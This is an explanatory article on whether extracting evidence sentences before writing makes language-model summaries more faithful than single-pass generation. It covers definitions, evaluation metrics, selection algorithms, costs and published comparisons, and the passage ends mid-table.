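# Extracting evidence first or summarising in one pass: which keeps language models closer to the source?

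## What does it mean to extract first and then write?

Automatic summarisation turns one or more documents into a shorter text that keeps the content a reader needs. Summaries written by large language models now nearly always read smoothly, but a fluent, relevant summary can still make claims that the source does not support. Someone who reads the summary instead of the source may struggle to notice them.

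In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) describe a BBC article on Zac Goldsmith, a Conservative member of parliament who had just won his party's nomination for mayor of London. One neural system of the time produced a summary that named him Nigel Goldsmith, identified him as leader of the rival party UKIP, and reported that he had already been elected mayor. Across 500 articles and four systems, three annotators unanimously marked at least one word as unsupported in 73 to 79% of the one-sentence summaries.

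Models have improved a lot since then, but the problem remains. Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026), in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, asked people to rate human-written summaries against those of five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The human summaries scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher on five-point scales for informativeness and faithfulness, while GPT and Claude scored higher on coherence. In medicine, published hallucination rates range from 1.47% to 61.6%, according to the reporting checklist *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*. This wide range probably reflects differences in task and definition as much as differences between models.

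One proposed remedy is to pick out the sentences that matter in the document first, then write the summary from them in a second step. The hope is that a model given thirty relevant sentences will invent less than one given the whole report. Whether it does, and how much content is lost, depends a good deal on what the model reads in the second step, which the usual names for the design tend not to make clear.

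### Faithful, true and complete

Extractive summarisation, as Zhang, Liu and Zhang (2023) define it in *Extractive Summarization via ChatGPT for Faithful Summary Generation*, takes a document of n sentences and returns m of them unchanged, with m much smaller than n. Abstractive summarisation writes new sentences, though in practice there is a sliding scale between the two, which Durmus, He and Diab (2020) broke into steps in *FEQA*. A summary sentence may reproduce a source sentence whole, copy a span from it, drop some of its words, fuse pieces of several sentences, or share hardly any wording with the source. Extractiveness is how much of a summary's wording comes straight from the source. It can be high even in a nominally abstractive system, and one such system in their study copied a whole sentence or an unbroken span for about 70% of its summary sentences on CNN and Daily Mail articles.

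A summary is faithful to the extent that its source supports what it says. Under the strict definition, one unsupported sentence makes the whole summary unfaithful, but most scores in use measure faithfulness by degree.

A hallucination is a claim in the summary that the source does not support. Maynez and colleagues separate intrinsic hallucinations, which misuse material from the source, from extrinsic ones, which bring in material from elsewhere. Durmus and colleagues use the word more narrowly, for information absent from the source, and classify information that conflicts with the source as contradiction. In their paper's opening example of a contradiction, an article gives 5 March 1898 as the birth date of the world's oldest person, and the summary says she died on that date. The two classifications do not fully match. For example, another summary of the Goldsmith article called his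 opponent Sadiq Khan a "former London mayor". This error is intrinsic because it recombines words from the article, but the resulting claim is absent from the article.

Faithfulness here means agreement with the source, whether or not a claim is true. The Goldsmith article never mentions the year of the election, but the journalist's summary correctly gives it as 2016. That addition is true but unfaithful, or accurate but inconsistent in the terms of *SummaC* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021). People disagree about whether such additions should count against a summary. Maynez and colleagues would accept them when they are correct, although over 90% of the hallucinations from even their best system were false. Liu and colleagues object that checking against the source alone penalises human writers, who add context on purpose more often than models do. In their data, however, human summaries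 fell below the model average under that rule on only one of the five datasets, the one whose instructions invited explanation of technical terms.

The source is still the natural standard for comparing pipeline designs, because extracting sentences from a document can only keep a summary faithful to that document. If the document is wrong, a faithful summary repeats the error.

Faithfulness also doesn't measure what the summary omits. Completeness, or recall, is the share of the source's relevant content that appears in the summary. *FineSurE* (2024), a scoring method that runs on a language model, computes it as the fraction of key facts on a list that can be inferred from the summary. *Learning to Control Summaries with Score Ranking* (2026) treats completeness and faithfulness as separate dimensions. For example, a summary that copies a single sentence from a long report is faithful but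 too incomplete to be of much use.

### The designs, stated formally

Write d for the source, treated as a set of sentences, and s for the summary. A language model defines a probability distribution over texts given its input, and generating a summary means sampling from that distribution. Single-pass generation, also known as end-to-end generation, does this in one call:

s ~ p(s | d)

A two-stage pipeline runs a selector first. The selector may be a language model or a simple ranking algorithm, and it returns the extract E, a subset of d. A writer then produces the summary in a separate call, and at this point the design forks. A restricted writer receives the extract and nothing else:

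s ~ p(s | E)

A guided writer receives the whole source too, with the extract marked or listed and an instruction to use it:

s ~ p(s | d, E)

A restricted writer's summary depends on the source only through E. If the selector misses a fact, the summary will miss it too, unless the writer happens to supply it from memory, in which case nothing in the extract supports it. A guided writer also has d as input, so it can recover the missed fact, but it can also use anything else the selector left out, because only an instruction holds it to the extract. Neither formula rules out hallucination, since even p(s | E) gives some probability to sentences that nothing in E supports.

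Published descriptions are imprecise about whether the writer sees the document as well as the extract. Zhang and colleagues call their pipeline "extract-then-generate", which suggests a restricted writer, but their equation conditions every token on both the document and the extract, so the writer is guided. Du, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Long Document Long Form Summarisation with Self-Planning*, describe a summary based solely on highlighted sentences, but their second call receives both the document and the highlights, with an instruction to rely on the highlights. The highlights are also not always extracts in the strict sense. A model generates them, and with meeting transcripts it may turn an utterance into a concise statement, so that E contains wording that d does not.

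Du and colleagues also test a third form, in which one call first lists the important sentences and then goes straight on to write the summary. (They label it "end-to-end", which invites confusion with single-pass generation.) By the chain rule of probability,

p(E, s | d) = p(E | d) × p(s | d, E)

and the last factor is the guided writer again. What separates the one-call form from a guided pipeline is therefore practical. In the pipeline the writer starts from a fresh context with a prompt about a single task, and a person or another program can inspect or replace E before any writing happens.

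When people have marked the relevant sentences in a source, researchers can measure how well a selector finds them. Selection recall is the share of the relevant sentences that the selector picked, and selection precision is the share of its picks that are relevant. Without such marks, researchers often build an oracle extract, typically by greedily adding the sentences that most increase word overlap with a human-written reference summary. The oracle extract estimates what near-ideal selection would achieve. A deployed system could not use one, because building it requires a reference summary, which is what the system is supposed to produce.

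### From memory limits to faithfulness

Early neural systems selected first for several reasons, and in at least one prominent case the main reason was limited memory. In *Generating Wikipedia by Summarizing Long Sequences*, Liu, Saleh and colleagues (2018) wanted a model to write the opening section of a Wikipedia article from its cited sources and web search results. The search results alone came to about 49,000 words for the median article. On a 16-gigabyte graphics card, one of their models ran out of memory when inputs exceeded 4,000 tokens, and a redesigned version could handle up to 11,000. So a selector ranked paragraphs by how well they matched the article's title, and the writing model received only the highest-ranked ones.

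The choice of selector mattered a great deal. With 500 tokens of input, the title-matching selector scored 34.2 on ROUGE-L, a measure of overlap with the real article. A "cheating" selector that had access to the real article, in effect an early oracle extract, raised this to 59.3.

The other two systems that people usually cite from that year had different motives. Chen and Bansal (2018), in *Fast Abstractive Summarization with Reinforce-Selected Sentence Rewriting*, criticised abstractive models for encoding long documents slowly and inaccurately and for producing repetitive text. Their selector picks sentences one after another, and their writer compresses and paraphrases each without access to the others. The model can therefore rewrite all the sentences in parallel, which made it 10 to 20 times faster than the best earlier system.

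Gehrmann, Deng and Rush (2018), in *Bottom-Up Abstractive Summarization*, thought that end-to-end models wrote fluently but chose their content badly. Their selector tags individual words, with recall above 60% and precision above 50%, and the system then blocks the writer from copying any untagged word. The writer still encodes the full text and can generate a blocked word from its own vocabulary, so the system is closer to a guided writer than to a restricted one.

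Most single documents now fit whole into a model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once, so memory limits no longer force developers to extract first. Du and colleagues worked only with documents that fit, and the articles in Zhang and colleagues' experiments averaged under 800 words. Zhang and colleagues say the purpose of their pipeline was to reduce hallucination. The other main reason to extract first is control. Du and colleagues argue that a model follows instructions more reliably when each call has one task, that a developer can replace the selector without changing the writer, and that an explicit list of sentences gives more control over what the summary will contain. They also hope for traceability, which depends on attribution, a link from a summary sentence to the source text that supports it. Extracting first requires a second call, which takes more time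 and computation.

These are claims about faithfulness, coverage and ease of checking, so the evidence for them is only as good as the measures behind it.

### How the measures work, and what they miss

*ROUGE* (2004) introduced the oldest measure still in wide use. It counts the words, word sequences and word pairs that a summary shares with human-written reference summaries. ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2 count single words and two-word sequences, and ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that both texts contain in the same order. The calculation doesn't use the source, so a false claim lowers the score only slightly if the surrounding words match. The summary that wrongly described Goldsmith as a UKIP leader and mayor scored 45.7 on ROUGE-1, above the best system's average of 38.4 in that study. Across the study, ROUGE scores correlated with human judgements of faithfulness at only 0.16 to 0.20.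 The references are not reliably faithful either, as annotators found unsupported material in 77% of the BBC's own summary sentences.

Entailment scores compare the summary with its source, using natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one text follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. SummaC, the method of Laban and colleagues, splits both texts into sentences and estimates the probability that each source sentence entails each summary sentence. It then averages the highest probability for each summary sentence. In their worked example, three summary sentences have best matches of 0.98, 0.99 and 0.04, which gives a score of 0.67. The same inference model gave 0.91 when applied to the whole document and summary at once, failing to flag the sentence whose best match was 0.04. Du and colleagues report SummaC-Conv, a trained variant that replaces the maximum with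 a small learned layer that takes in all the probabilities for each summary sentence.

AlignScore works similarly. Wang, Kulkarni and Qi (2024) explain in *Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency* that a trained model compares each summary sentence with source chunks of roughly 350 tokens, keeps the best match score for each sentence and averages them. They also found it brittle. Changing "Marie Louise" to "Mari Louze" left a score at 0.97, while changing "2,000 ft" to "2000 ft" lowered one from 0.98 to 0.02.

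Calculating the score this way has two weaknesses. Averaging can hide an unsupported sentence among supported ones, and a claim that draws on several distant passages may score poorly because no single sentence or chunk entails it. Maynez and colleagues point out that a document always entails its own first sentence, so anyone can game such a score by copying that sentence, and extractive summaries can get inflated scores even when no one intends to cheat. The score also doesn't measure completeness.

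The earlier comparisons use two other automatic checks. FactCC is a classifier trained on summaries with artificially inserted errors. QuestEval generates questions from both the summary and the source and compares the answers from the two texts.

Atomic-fact scores use a finer unit than the sentence. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, break a text into short statements that carry one piece of information each, and compute

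FActScore = supported atomic facts ÷ all atomic facts in the text

Min and colleagues counted how many of the facts in biographies were supported by Wikipedia. For summaries, the facts are checked against the source instead, and a language model usually both splits the text into facts and checks them. Checking facts rather than whole sentences helps, since 40% of ChatGPT's sentences in their data mixed supported and unsupported information. But every fact has equal weight, so a wrong drug dose counts no more than a wrong adjective. The score also measures only precision, as Min and colleagues acknowledge, so a system can raise it by writing less.

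An LLM judge is a language model instructed to score or compare summaries. In *Play Favorites* (2025), a study of judges' bias towards their own output, the judge rates faithfulness by giving an explanation and then choosing one of five answers, from none of the content being faithful to all of it. An answer such as "most" does not show where the error is. *Blind to the Human Touch* (2026) lists length and order among the known biases of judges. In their comparison of human and model summaries, Liu and colleagues discarded every judge's ratings of its own summaries in case it favoured them. Judges can also disagree with human raters about which design is better.

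Researchers validate everything else against human ratings, but people find rating hard. When Durmus and colleagues collected faithfulness labels for one system, an average of 95% of annotators sided with the majority on its near-extractive summaries and 70% on its highly abstractive ones. Benchmarks usually ask for one label per summary and assume that annotators apply the strict rule, which rates a summary by its lowest-rated sentence. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, tested this assumption by having five language models rate every sentence separately. They then compared how well the lowest and the average sentence rating tracked the human label. The average tracked it better with all five models on two of the four benchmarks, and with three of the five on the other two.

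The authors then reviewed 78 sentences that all five models had flagged in summaries humans had labelled faithful, and found that 61 were unfaithful. Humans may well pass a summary like the one in the SummaC example, which has two sound sentences and one false one. An automatic score may therefore agree closely with human labels because it misses the same local errors.

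## How does a two-stage pipeline work, step by step?

Suppose someone wants a two-sentence summary of this report of a medical trial (both the trial and the report are invented):

1. High blood pressure raises the risk of stroke.
2. The trial enrolled 400 adults with high blood pressure.
3. Half took the new drug and half took a placebo.
4. Patients recorded their pressure at home every morning.
5. After 12 weeks, systolic pressure had fallen by 14 mmHg in the drug group.
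6. It had fallen by 5 mmHg in the placebo group.
7. Dizziness affected 18% of the drug group and 6% of the placebo group.
8. Nine people in the drug group stopped treatment because of it.
9. The trial excluded people with kidney disease.
10. The manufacturer paid for the trial.

Most pipelines start by splitting the source into sentences like this, usually with off-the-shelf software. Once the sentences are numbered, the extract can be a list such as 2, 3, 5, 6, 7, 8, which a program can turn back into the exact source wording. Some systems select shorter spans instead. *At Which Level Should We Extract?* (2020) gives two reasons to consider this: whole sentences can include unnecessary detail, and they may repeat each other.

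### Selecting the sentences

Some selectors need no training and no language model. Erkan and Radev (2011), in *LexRank*, treat a sentence as important if it resembles many others. They represent each sentence by its word counts and give rare words more weight, using the inverse document frequency log(N/n), where N is the number of documents in a large collection and n is the number that contain the word. The similarity of two sentences is the cosine between their weighted counts. Pairs above a chosen threshold get a link, and the centrality p of each sentence u then solves

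p(u) = Σ p(v) ÷ deg(v)

where the sum runs over the sentences v linked to u, and deg(v) is the number of links that v has. Each sentence thus passes its centrality on to its neighbours in equal shares. The threshold matters a lot. In an example with eleven sentences from news reports about Iraq, the best-connected sentence had nine links at a threshold of 0.1, but at 0.3 it had only the link that every sentence has to itself.

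In the trial report, sentences 5 to 8 share phrases such as "drug group" and would probably score well. Sentence 9 shares little wording with the rest and would score badly, although a doctor with a kidney patient needs it more than any other sentence. Du and colleagues also found that LexRank often picked short sentences and section headings.

A trained classifier can learn other signs of importance, but it needs documents in which someone has marked the right sentences, and most summarisation datasets contain only documents and human-written summaries. *SummaRuNNer* (2016) derives the missing labels from the summaries with the greedy algorithm that also builds oracle extracts:

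1. Start with an empty extract.
2. For each remaining sentence, compute the ROUGE score that the extract would have against the reference summary if that sentence joined it.
3. Add the sentence that gives the highest score, as long as this improves on the current score.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no sentence improves the score.

The chosen sentences get the label 1 and the others 0, and the classifier learns to predict these labels from the document alone. *GSum* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2020) uses a variant that adds ROUGE-1 to ROUGE-2 and caps the number of sentences.

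Suppose the reference summary of the trial reads: "Systolic pressure fell by 14 mmHg in the drug group and 5 mmHg in the placebo group. Dizziness affected 18% of the drug group." ROUGE-1 F1 is twice the number of shared words divided by the combined length of the two texts. Sentence 7 scores highest on its own, at 0.59, and adding sentence 5 raises the score to 0.78. Adding sentence 6 would lower it to 0.75, because only three of its ten words produce new matches. The algorithm therefore stops, and sentence 6 gets the label 0 even though its figure appears in the reference.

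The greedy search scores 27 candidate extracts here, while an exhaustive search would score 1,023, and the gap grows exponentially with the length of the document. But the labels it produces are somewhat arbitrary. *Enumeration of Extractive Oracle Summaries* (2017) found that greedy extracts reached about 90% of the best possible ROUGE score, often with different sentences from those in the optimal extract. The Jaccard index of the two sets (the number of sentences in both divided by the number in either) averaged between 0.42 and 0.54. A classifier trained on greedy labels may therefore learn to reject sentences that belong in the best extract. Labels that score each sentence separately have a different flaw, since the goal, as *Text Summarization with Oracle Expectation* (2022) puts it, is "a good set of sentences rather than a set of good sentences".

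A developer using a large language model can skip the training and ask the model for the important sentences. However, in Zhang and colleagues' experiments, ChatGPT chose sentences closer to the start of news articles than those in the oracle extracts, and adding worked examples to the prompt strengthened this bias. Du and colleagues warn that changing the prompt may also change which sentences the model selects.

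The model can answer with sentence numbers or with the text itself. If it gives numbers, it can't invent a quotation, because a program copies the sentences and can reject a number that doesn't exist. It can still give the number of the wrong sentence. Asking for text lets the model pick out part of a sentence, but then it can misquote. Slobodkin, Hirsch and colleagues (2024) handle this in *Attribute First, then Generate* by searching the source for every span the model returns and dropping any they can't find. The check is strict enough that if the model returns "systolic pressure fell by 14 mmHg" where sentence 5 has "had fallen", the trial's main result is dropped from the extract.

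Constrained decoding prevents misquotation while the model is writing. At each step, the software sets the score of any forbidden token to minus infinity, so the model can't choose it. Slobodkin and colleagues use this method with their fine-tuned models to forbid any sequence of n tokens that doesn't occur in the source. The guarantee is stronger when n is larger. Suppose the software checks four words at a time. Sentences 5 and 6 both contain "had fallen by" and "mmHg in the", so the model could cross from one sentence to the other and back, producing "systolic pressure had fallen by 5 mmHg in the drug group". Every four-word sequence in that span occurs in the report, but the claim is false. Searching the report for the whole span would catch the error.

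Attribution methods work backwards from a finished text. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, first have the model write its output from the full source. They then remove random sets of sentences, keeping each sentence with probability one half, and measure how probable the same output is given what remains. Finally they fit a linear model to the results:

log(P ÷ (1 − P)) ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w₁₀v₁₀

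P is the probability of the original output, vᵢ is 1 if sentence i stayed in and 0 otherwise, and the weight wᵢ becomes that sentence's score. The fitting method, LASSO, pushes most weights to zero, which suits the task because a generated statement usually depends on only a few sentences. It also needs fewer measurements as a result. In one example, 32 measurements were enough for a source of 98 sentences.

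If a draft summary of the trial reports the fall of 14 mmHg, removing sentence 5 makes the draft much less probable, while removing sentence 10 hardly changes its probability. The score measures how much a sentence influenced the draft, not whether it supports what the draft says. If the draft wrongly presented sentence 6 as the result for the drug, sentence 6 would still score highly. This helps with tracing errors but makes the method less useful for selecting evidence. A sentence that was not used in the draft, such as the exclusion of kidney patients, will tend to score near zero however important it is.

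Either kind of writer can use the scores. In question-answering experiments, Cohen-Wang and colleagues regenerated the answer from the top-scoring sentences alone, while Du and colleagues passed the sentences to their guided writer.

### Deciding how many sentences to keep

The simplest rule is to extract a fixed number of sentences. Zhang and colleagues took two from each BBC article or Reddit post, three from each CNN or Daily Mail article and six from each scientific paper. Du and colleagues took 30 from each government report or meeting transcript. A fixed number limits even a perfect selector. Suppose an expert marks sentences 2, 3, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9 of the trial report as relevant. A selector that must return three sentences can't exceed a recall of 3/7, and one that must return eight has to include at least one irrelevant sentence. An extract of sentences 2, 3, 5, 6, 7 and 8 has a precision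 of 1 and a recall of 6/7.

A score threshold lets the number of selected sentences vary with the document. Chouhan and Gertz (2025), in *heiDS at ArchEHR-QA 2025*, tested both approaches on 20 cases in which a patient asks a question about their hospital notes. They ranked the sentences in the notes by similarity to the question, then compared the selected sentences with those that annotators had labelled essential. The "autocut" rule ends the list where the steady decline in scores first breaks. The "elbow" rule ends it where the curve of ranked scores bends from high to low.

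| Rule | Selection precision | Selection recall |
|---|---|---|
| Top 3 sentences | 0.53 | 0.32 |
| Top 10 | 0.43 | 0.71 |
| Top 20 | 0.35 | 0.89 |
| All sentences (up to 54) | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| Autocut | 0.58 | 0.22 |
| Elbow | 0.48 | 0.66 |

The elbow rule did about as well as a fixed cutoff of ten. Its precision was slightly better and its recall slightly worse, and both methods had an F1 score, which combines the two measures, of 0.50. The elbow rule's main advantage is therefore that nobody has to choose the number. Autocut stopped far too early and missed more than three quarters of the essential sentences.

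Another option is to run a prompted selector several times and keep the sentences that enough runs select. Requiring more agreement can only shrink the extract, so recall falls or stays the same. Precision should rise if the wrong choices vary from run to run, but voting won't remove a consistent bias, such as a preference for early sentences. Voting also helps only if the runs differ, which normally requires a higher temperature (the setting that controls randomness). However, Chouhan and Gertz saw some variation in their generated answers even at a temperature of 0.001.

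When the writer works only from the selected text, missing a relevant sentence is worse than selecting an irrelevant one. The writer can leave out an irrelevant sentence, and Slobodkin and colleagues rely on their later steps to do this, but it can't recover a missing one. It therefore makes sense to select generously with this design.

### Writing from the extract

A restricted writer that receives only sentences 2, 3, 5, 6, 7 and 8 might produce this summary:

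> In a trial of 400 adults with high blood pressure, systolic pressure fell by 14 mmHg over 12 weeks on a new drug and by 5 mmHg on a placebo. Dizziness was three times as common on the drug (18% against 6%), and nine people stopped taking the drug as a result.

This writer can't draw on sentences 1, 4, 9 and 10, but it can still add details from its training. Because many drug trials are randomised and double-blind, it could easily have begun with "In a randomised, double-blind trial", even though the report doesn't mention randomisation or blinding. It could also swap the two pressure figures.

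An extracted sentence can also lose its meaning without the sentences around it. If the selector had returned sentence 8 without sentence 7, the writer would have had to guess why nine people stopped treatment.

A guided writer also has the full source, so it can look up details missing from the extract. Du and colleagues' prompt for government reports lists the extracted sentences after the full report. Slobodkin and colleagues insert tags into the source before and after each selected span. Dou and colleagues trained their writer rather than prompting it. At each layer of their network, the part that generates the summary attends to the extract and then to the full source. They hoped that the second step would fill in details such as the name behind a pronoun.

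Because the guided writer has the whole report, it might also add that the manufacturer paid for the trial, which the selector left out. The summary would still be faithful, since the fact is in sentence 10, but a reader checking the extract would find no support for it.

Slobodkin and colleagues put a planning step between selection and writing. A model sorts the selected spans into ordered groups, one for each sentence of the planned summary. For the trial, the groups could be {2, 3, 5, 6} for the effect on blood pressure and {7, 8} for the side effect. The writer then produces one sentence at a time from

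p(sᵢ₊₁ | s₁, …, sᵢ, Cᵢ₊₁)

where s₁ to sᵢ are the summary sentences so far and Cᵢ₊₁ is the next group. Because each summary sentence has its own group, the system can cite that group as its evidence, and whether this makes checking easier is a separate question.

The formula describes a restricted writer, but only one of their two implementations is restricted. Their fine-tuned writer receives a single group of spans and the sentences already written. Their prompted writer, which uses Google's Gemini, receives the documents with the current group marked. Each document is cut off after its last marked span, but the writer can still use the unmarked text before that point.

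When the restricted version writes the second sentence about the trial, it receives sentences 7 and 8 and the first summary sentence. It can no longer take a figure directly from sentence 5, but it can repeat a mistake from the first summary sentence. Hiding the earlier summary sentences would prevent this but make the text less coherent. When Slobodkin and colleagues tried hiding them in the prompted version, they judged that about 30% of 113 sentences had been more cohesive when the model was given the earlier text, mostly because they referred back to people and things more naturally.

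Chen and Bansal's writer is stricter still because it rewrites each extracted sentence in isolation. Given sentence 6, it would have no information about what had fallen by 5 mmHg. It also couldn't write the comparison in the first sentence of the summary above, which needs both sentences 5 and 6.

### Training the selector and the writer together

Developers who train both parts usually want the selector to learn which sentences lead to a good summary. But the usual training method adjusts a network by following small changes in its error, which doesn't work when the selector can only take a sentence or leave it. Reinforcement learning avoids this problem by trying selections, scoring the results and making the selections that score well more probable.

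Chen and Bansal first train the parts separately. They pair each sentence of the reference summary with the most similar sentence in the source, then train the selector to pick these source sentences and the writer to rewrite them as the summary sentences. Starting with untrained parts would fail, because the selector would send the writer irrelevant sentences and the writer's poor output would give the selector no useful feedback. They then freeze the writer and continue training the selector. The selector picks a sentence, the writer rewrites it, and the selector's reward is the ROUGE-L score of the result against the corresponding reference sentence.

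The selector can also stop, and its reward for stopping is the ROUGE-1 score of the whole summary. Any extra sentence brings no reward, so the selector also learns how many sentences to extract. Freezing the writer protects its fluency, since a writer trained directly on ROUGE can learn to raise the score with clumsy text.

*Summary Level Training of Sentence Rewriting for Abstractive Summarization* (2019) criticises the sentence-by-sentence reward, because sentences that each match a reference sentence well don't necessarily make the best summary together. Rewarding the summary as a whole avoids that problem. With either method, a ROUGE reward trains the selector to imitate reference summaries, so faithfulness improves only as far as the references are faithful.

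Recent work trains language models as selectors with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). *Learning to Extract Rational Evidence via Reinforcement Learning for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) applies it to question answering. For each question, the model generates a group of responses that contain reasoning, extracted evidence and answers. Each response then gets an advantage, which determines how strongly training encourages or discourages it:

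advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Four responses with rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6 get advantages of about −1.4, 0, 0 and 1.4. Rewards of 0.79, 0.80, 0.80 and 0.81 give the same advantages, so the paper warns that the method can magnify trivial differences. *ClueWeaver* (2026) uses GRPO to train two agents, each with its own reward, that find and reason about evidence in long works of fiction.

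Trained writers face a further problem. Developers often train them on oracle extracts, but in use they receive whatever the selector predicts. It seems natural to train on predicted extracts instead, so that training matches use. Dou and colleagues tested this with a guided writer on CNN and Daily Mail articles, and it made things worse:

| Extracts in training | Extracts in testing | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|
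| Oracle | Oracle | 55.18 |
| Oracle | Predicted | 43.78 |
| Predicted | Predicted | 41.61 |
| Predicted | Oracle | 43.07 |

The same kind of model scored 41.58 without any extract, almost the same as when it was trained and tested on predicted extracts. Dou and colleagues suspect that the writer learns to ignore extracts when those in training are only loosely related to the reference summaries. The bottom row supports this, since even oracle extracts helped that writer very little. *Abstractive and mixed summarization for long-single documents* (2020) describes another system in which training on oracle extracts worked better, but its writer also receives part of the document. A fully restricted writer receives only the extract and can't ignore it in the same way, so the result may not carry over.

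Only part of the drop from 55.18 to 43.78 comes from the mismatch, because any writer would score higher with an extract chosen to match the reference summary.

*DYLE* (2021) trains the selector and the writer jointly. During training, the writer receives oracle passages, plus some of the selector's own choices when there are too few. This makes the writer less dependent on the oracle and lets it learn from useful passages that the greedy search missed. A prompted writer avoids the mismatch because it hasn't been trained on oracle extracts, but it also hasn't learned to rely on an extract.

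### Counting the calls and tokens

The trial report has 96 words, the six-sentence extract 67 and the summary 52. The table below counts words instead of tokens, leaves out the instructions, and assumes that the selector and planner answer with sentence numbers, each counted as one word.

| Design | Model calls | Words read | Words written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single pass | 1 | 96 | 52 |
| Restricted writer | 2 | 163 | 58 |
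| Guided writer, extract listed after the source | 2 | 259 | 58 |
| Planning, then a restricted writer, one sentence at a time | 4 | 260 | 64 |
| Planning, then a guided writer, one sentence at a time | 4 | 414 | 64 |

When the source is long and the extract is short, a restricted writer, which sees only the extract, adds little to the text the model processes. A guided writer, which also sees the source, roughly doubles it. Writing the summary one sentence at a time with the source in view adds another full pass through the source for each sentence. Using LexRank to select the evidence would remove the model call for that step.

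Measured token use and running time are higher, partly because many selectors copy out text instead of giving numbers. In Slobodkin and colleagues' tests on sets of news articles, a single pass with Gemini read 6,879 tokens on average. The pipeline read 30,307, or 4.4 times as many: 6,879 to select, 6,425 to plan and 17,003 to write. It wrote 695 tokens, including 551 in copied spans, compared with 177 for the single pass. Each summary took about 44 seconds, 33 of them on selection, compared with 7 seconds for the single pass.

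Attribution by removing sentences takes still more computation. For the trial report, the model would read about 3,200 words over 32 measurements, since each measurement includes the draft summary and, on average, half the source. With ten sentences, removing each one in turn would take less computation, because random removal saves work only when the source has more sentences than there are measurements. Du and colleagues needed about 10 hours on four graphics cards to run ContextCite on 300 government reports. Generating highlights and summaries for a dataset took them 30 to 60 minutes on two cards.

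*Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) reduces this computation by removing text only during training. Attention weights record how strongly each part of a model draws on each earlier token. Simply averaging them gives an unreliable measure of influence, so the method learns how much to rely on each part by comparing its weights with the measured effects of removing text. It can then score the sources of a new output without removing anything, with accuracy comparable to that of methods that repeat the removals every time.

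## Does extracting first make summaries more faithful?

Extracting evidence first probably makes summaries more faithful, but only by a few percentage points and not in every setting. Three studies have compared a two-stage pipeline with single-pass generation by the same language model, and the pipeline scored higher on faithfulness in most tests. The results range from a 51-point gain to a small loss, and much of that variation comes from how the researchers measured faithfulness.

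### Large gains on a doubtful measure

Zhang and colleagues ran the earliest of the three comparisons in April 2023, using gpt-3.5-turbo, the model that then ran ChatGPT. They randomly sampled 1,000 documents from each of four test sets. The single-pass prompt asked for a summary. The pipeline first had the model extract a few sentences, then prompted it to "revise the extracted summary based on the document" and include the extract's information. They also tried the second step with oracle extracts.

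| Documents | FactCC, single pass | FactCC, own extract | FactCC, oracle extract | ROUGE-L, single pass | ROUGE-L, own extract | ROUGE-L, oracle extract |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN and Daily Mail | 6.35 | 51.65 | 53.67 | 28.39 | 29.16 | 33.32 |
| BBC | 5.42 | 55.73 | 55.03 | 20.21 | 18.55 | 21.10 |
| Reddit | 9.46 | 60.40 | 59.75 | 18.54 | 18.26 | 19.37 |
| Scientific papers | 8.37 | 26.38 | 27.35 | 28.46 | 26.50 | 26.51 |

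Human annotators found far fewer errors in ChatGPT's news summaries than its FactCC score of 6.35 suggests. Taken literally, that score means that about 94% of its summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles contained an error, and Zhang and colleagues read the low scores as a sign of widespread hallucination. In *RAGTruth*, by Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024), two annotators examined each of 943 news summaries by the June 2023 version of gpt-3.5-turbo, including 628 of CNN and Daily Mail articles. They found hallucinations in 54, just under 6%, even though the rules counted a true statement as a hallucination if the article didn't contain it. The prompts and articles differed from those in the pipeline experiment, but that can hardly explain the gap between 6% and 94%. If only about 6 summaries in 100 had an error to begin with, no pipeline could have repaired 45 in 100.

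A more likely explanation is that FactCC gives reworded text lower scores. *Abstractiveness Metrics for Evaluating Text Summarization* (2026) criticises it for failing to distinguish a mildly paraphrased sentence from a completely fabricated one. A summariser that stays close to the wording of an extract would then score far better than one that paraphrases freely, even if neither made any mistakes.

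QuestEval, the other faithfulness measure in the study, rose much less, from 45.32 to 51.72 on the CNN and Daily Mail articles and by between 1.5 and 8.7 points on the other three sets. Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, compared the scores of summaries before and after people corrected the errors in them by hand. QuestEval scores showed no meaningful improvement after the corrections, so it is hard to know what a rise of six points reflects.

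The oracle extracts are informative in spite of these problems. They made almost no difference to faithfulness, and on two of the four sets the scores were slightly lower than with the model's own extracts. But on the news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail they raised ROUGE-L by about four points. This makes sense, because a source supports all of its own sentences, including the unimportant ones. A poor choice of sentences therefore gives the writer material that is just as safe to repeat, and what suffers is the content. (Part of the ROUGE-L gain is built in, as with any oracle extract.)

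Zhang and colleagues also conclude that the pipeline kept quality similar or improved it, based partly on scores from an LLM judge. However, the paper gives two different scores for the single-pass baseline on each set of articles. On CNN and Daily Mail articles, the pipeline scored 3.50, while the baseline scored 3.24 in the pipeline comparison but 3.46 in the main results. On BBC articles, the pipeline scored 2.28, while the baseline scored 2.67 in the comparison but 3.47 in the main results. Both lower baseline scores match the main results for ChatGPT's purely extractive summaries, so someone probably copied the wrong row. With the higher baselines, the pipeline's gain on CNN and Daily Mail articles shrinks to just 0.04 points, and its loss on BBC articles grows from 0.39 to 1.19.

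### Two measures that disagree

Du and colleagues ran a more varied comparison in 2025, testing three open models on 300 government reports (GovReport) and 272 questions about meeting transcripts (QMSum). They compared direct prompting, the single-pass baseline, with three designs that select content first. The one-call design produces the highlights and the summary in one response. The two-step design passes the highlights to a writer, which uses them to guide the summary. The LexRank design replaces the model's highlights with sentences chosen by that ranking algorithm. Du and colleagues describe the writer as working from the selected content but don't state whether it also received the document.

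The faithfulness measures were SummaC and FActScore, with GPT-4o mini as the fact checker.

| Model | Design | GovReport SummaC | GovReport FActScore | GovReport summary length (tokens) | QMSum SummaC | QMSum FActScore |
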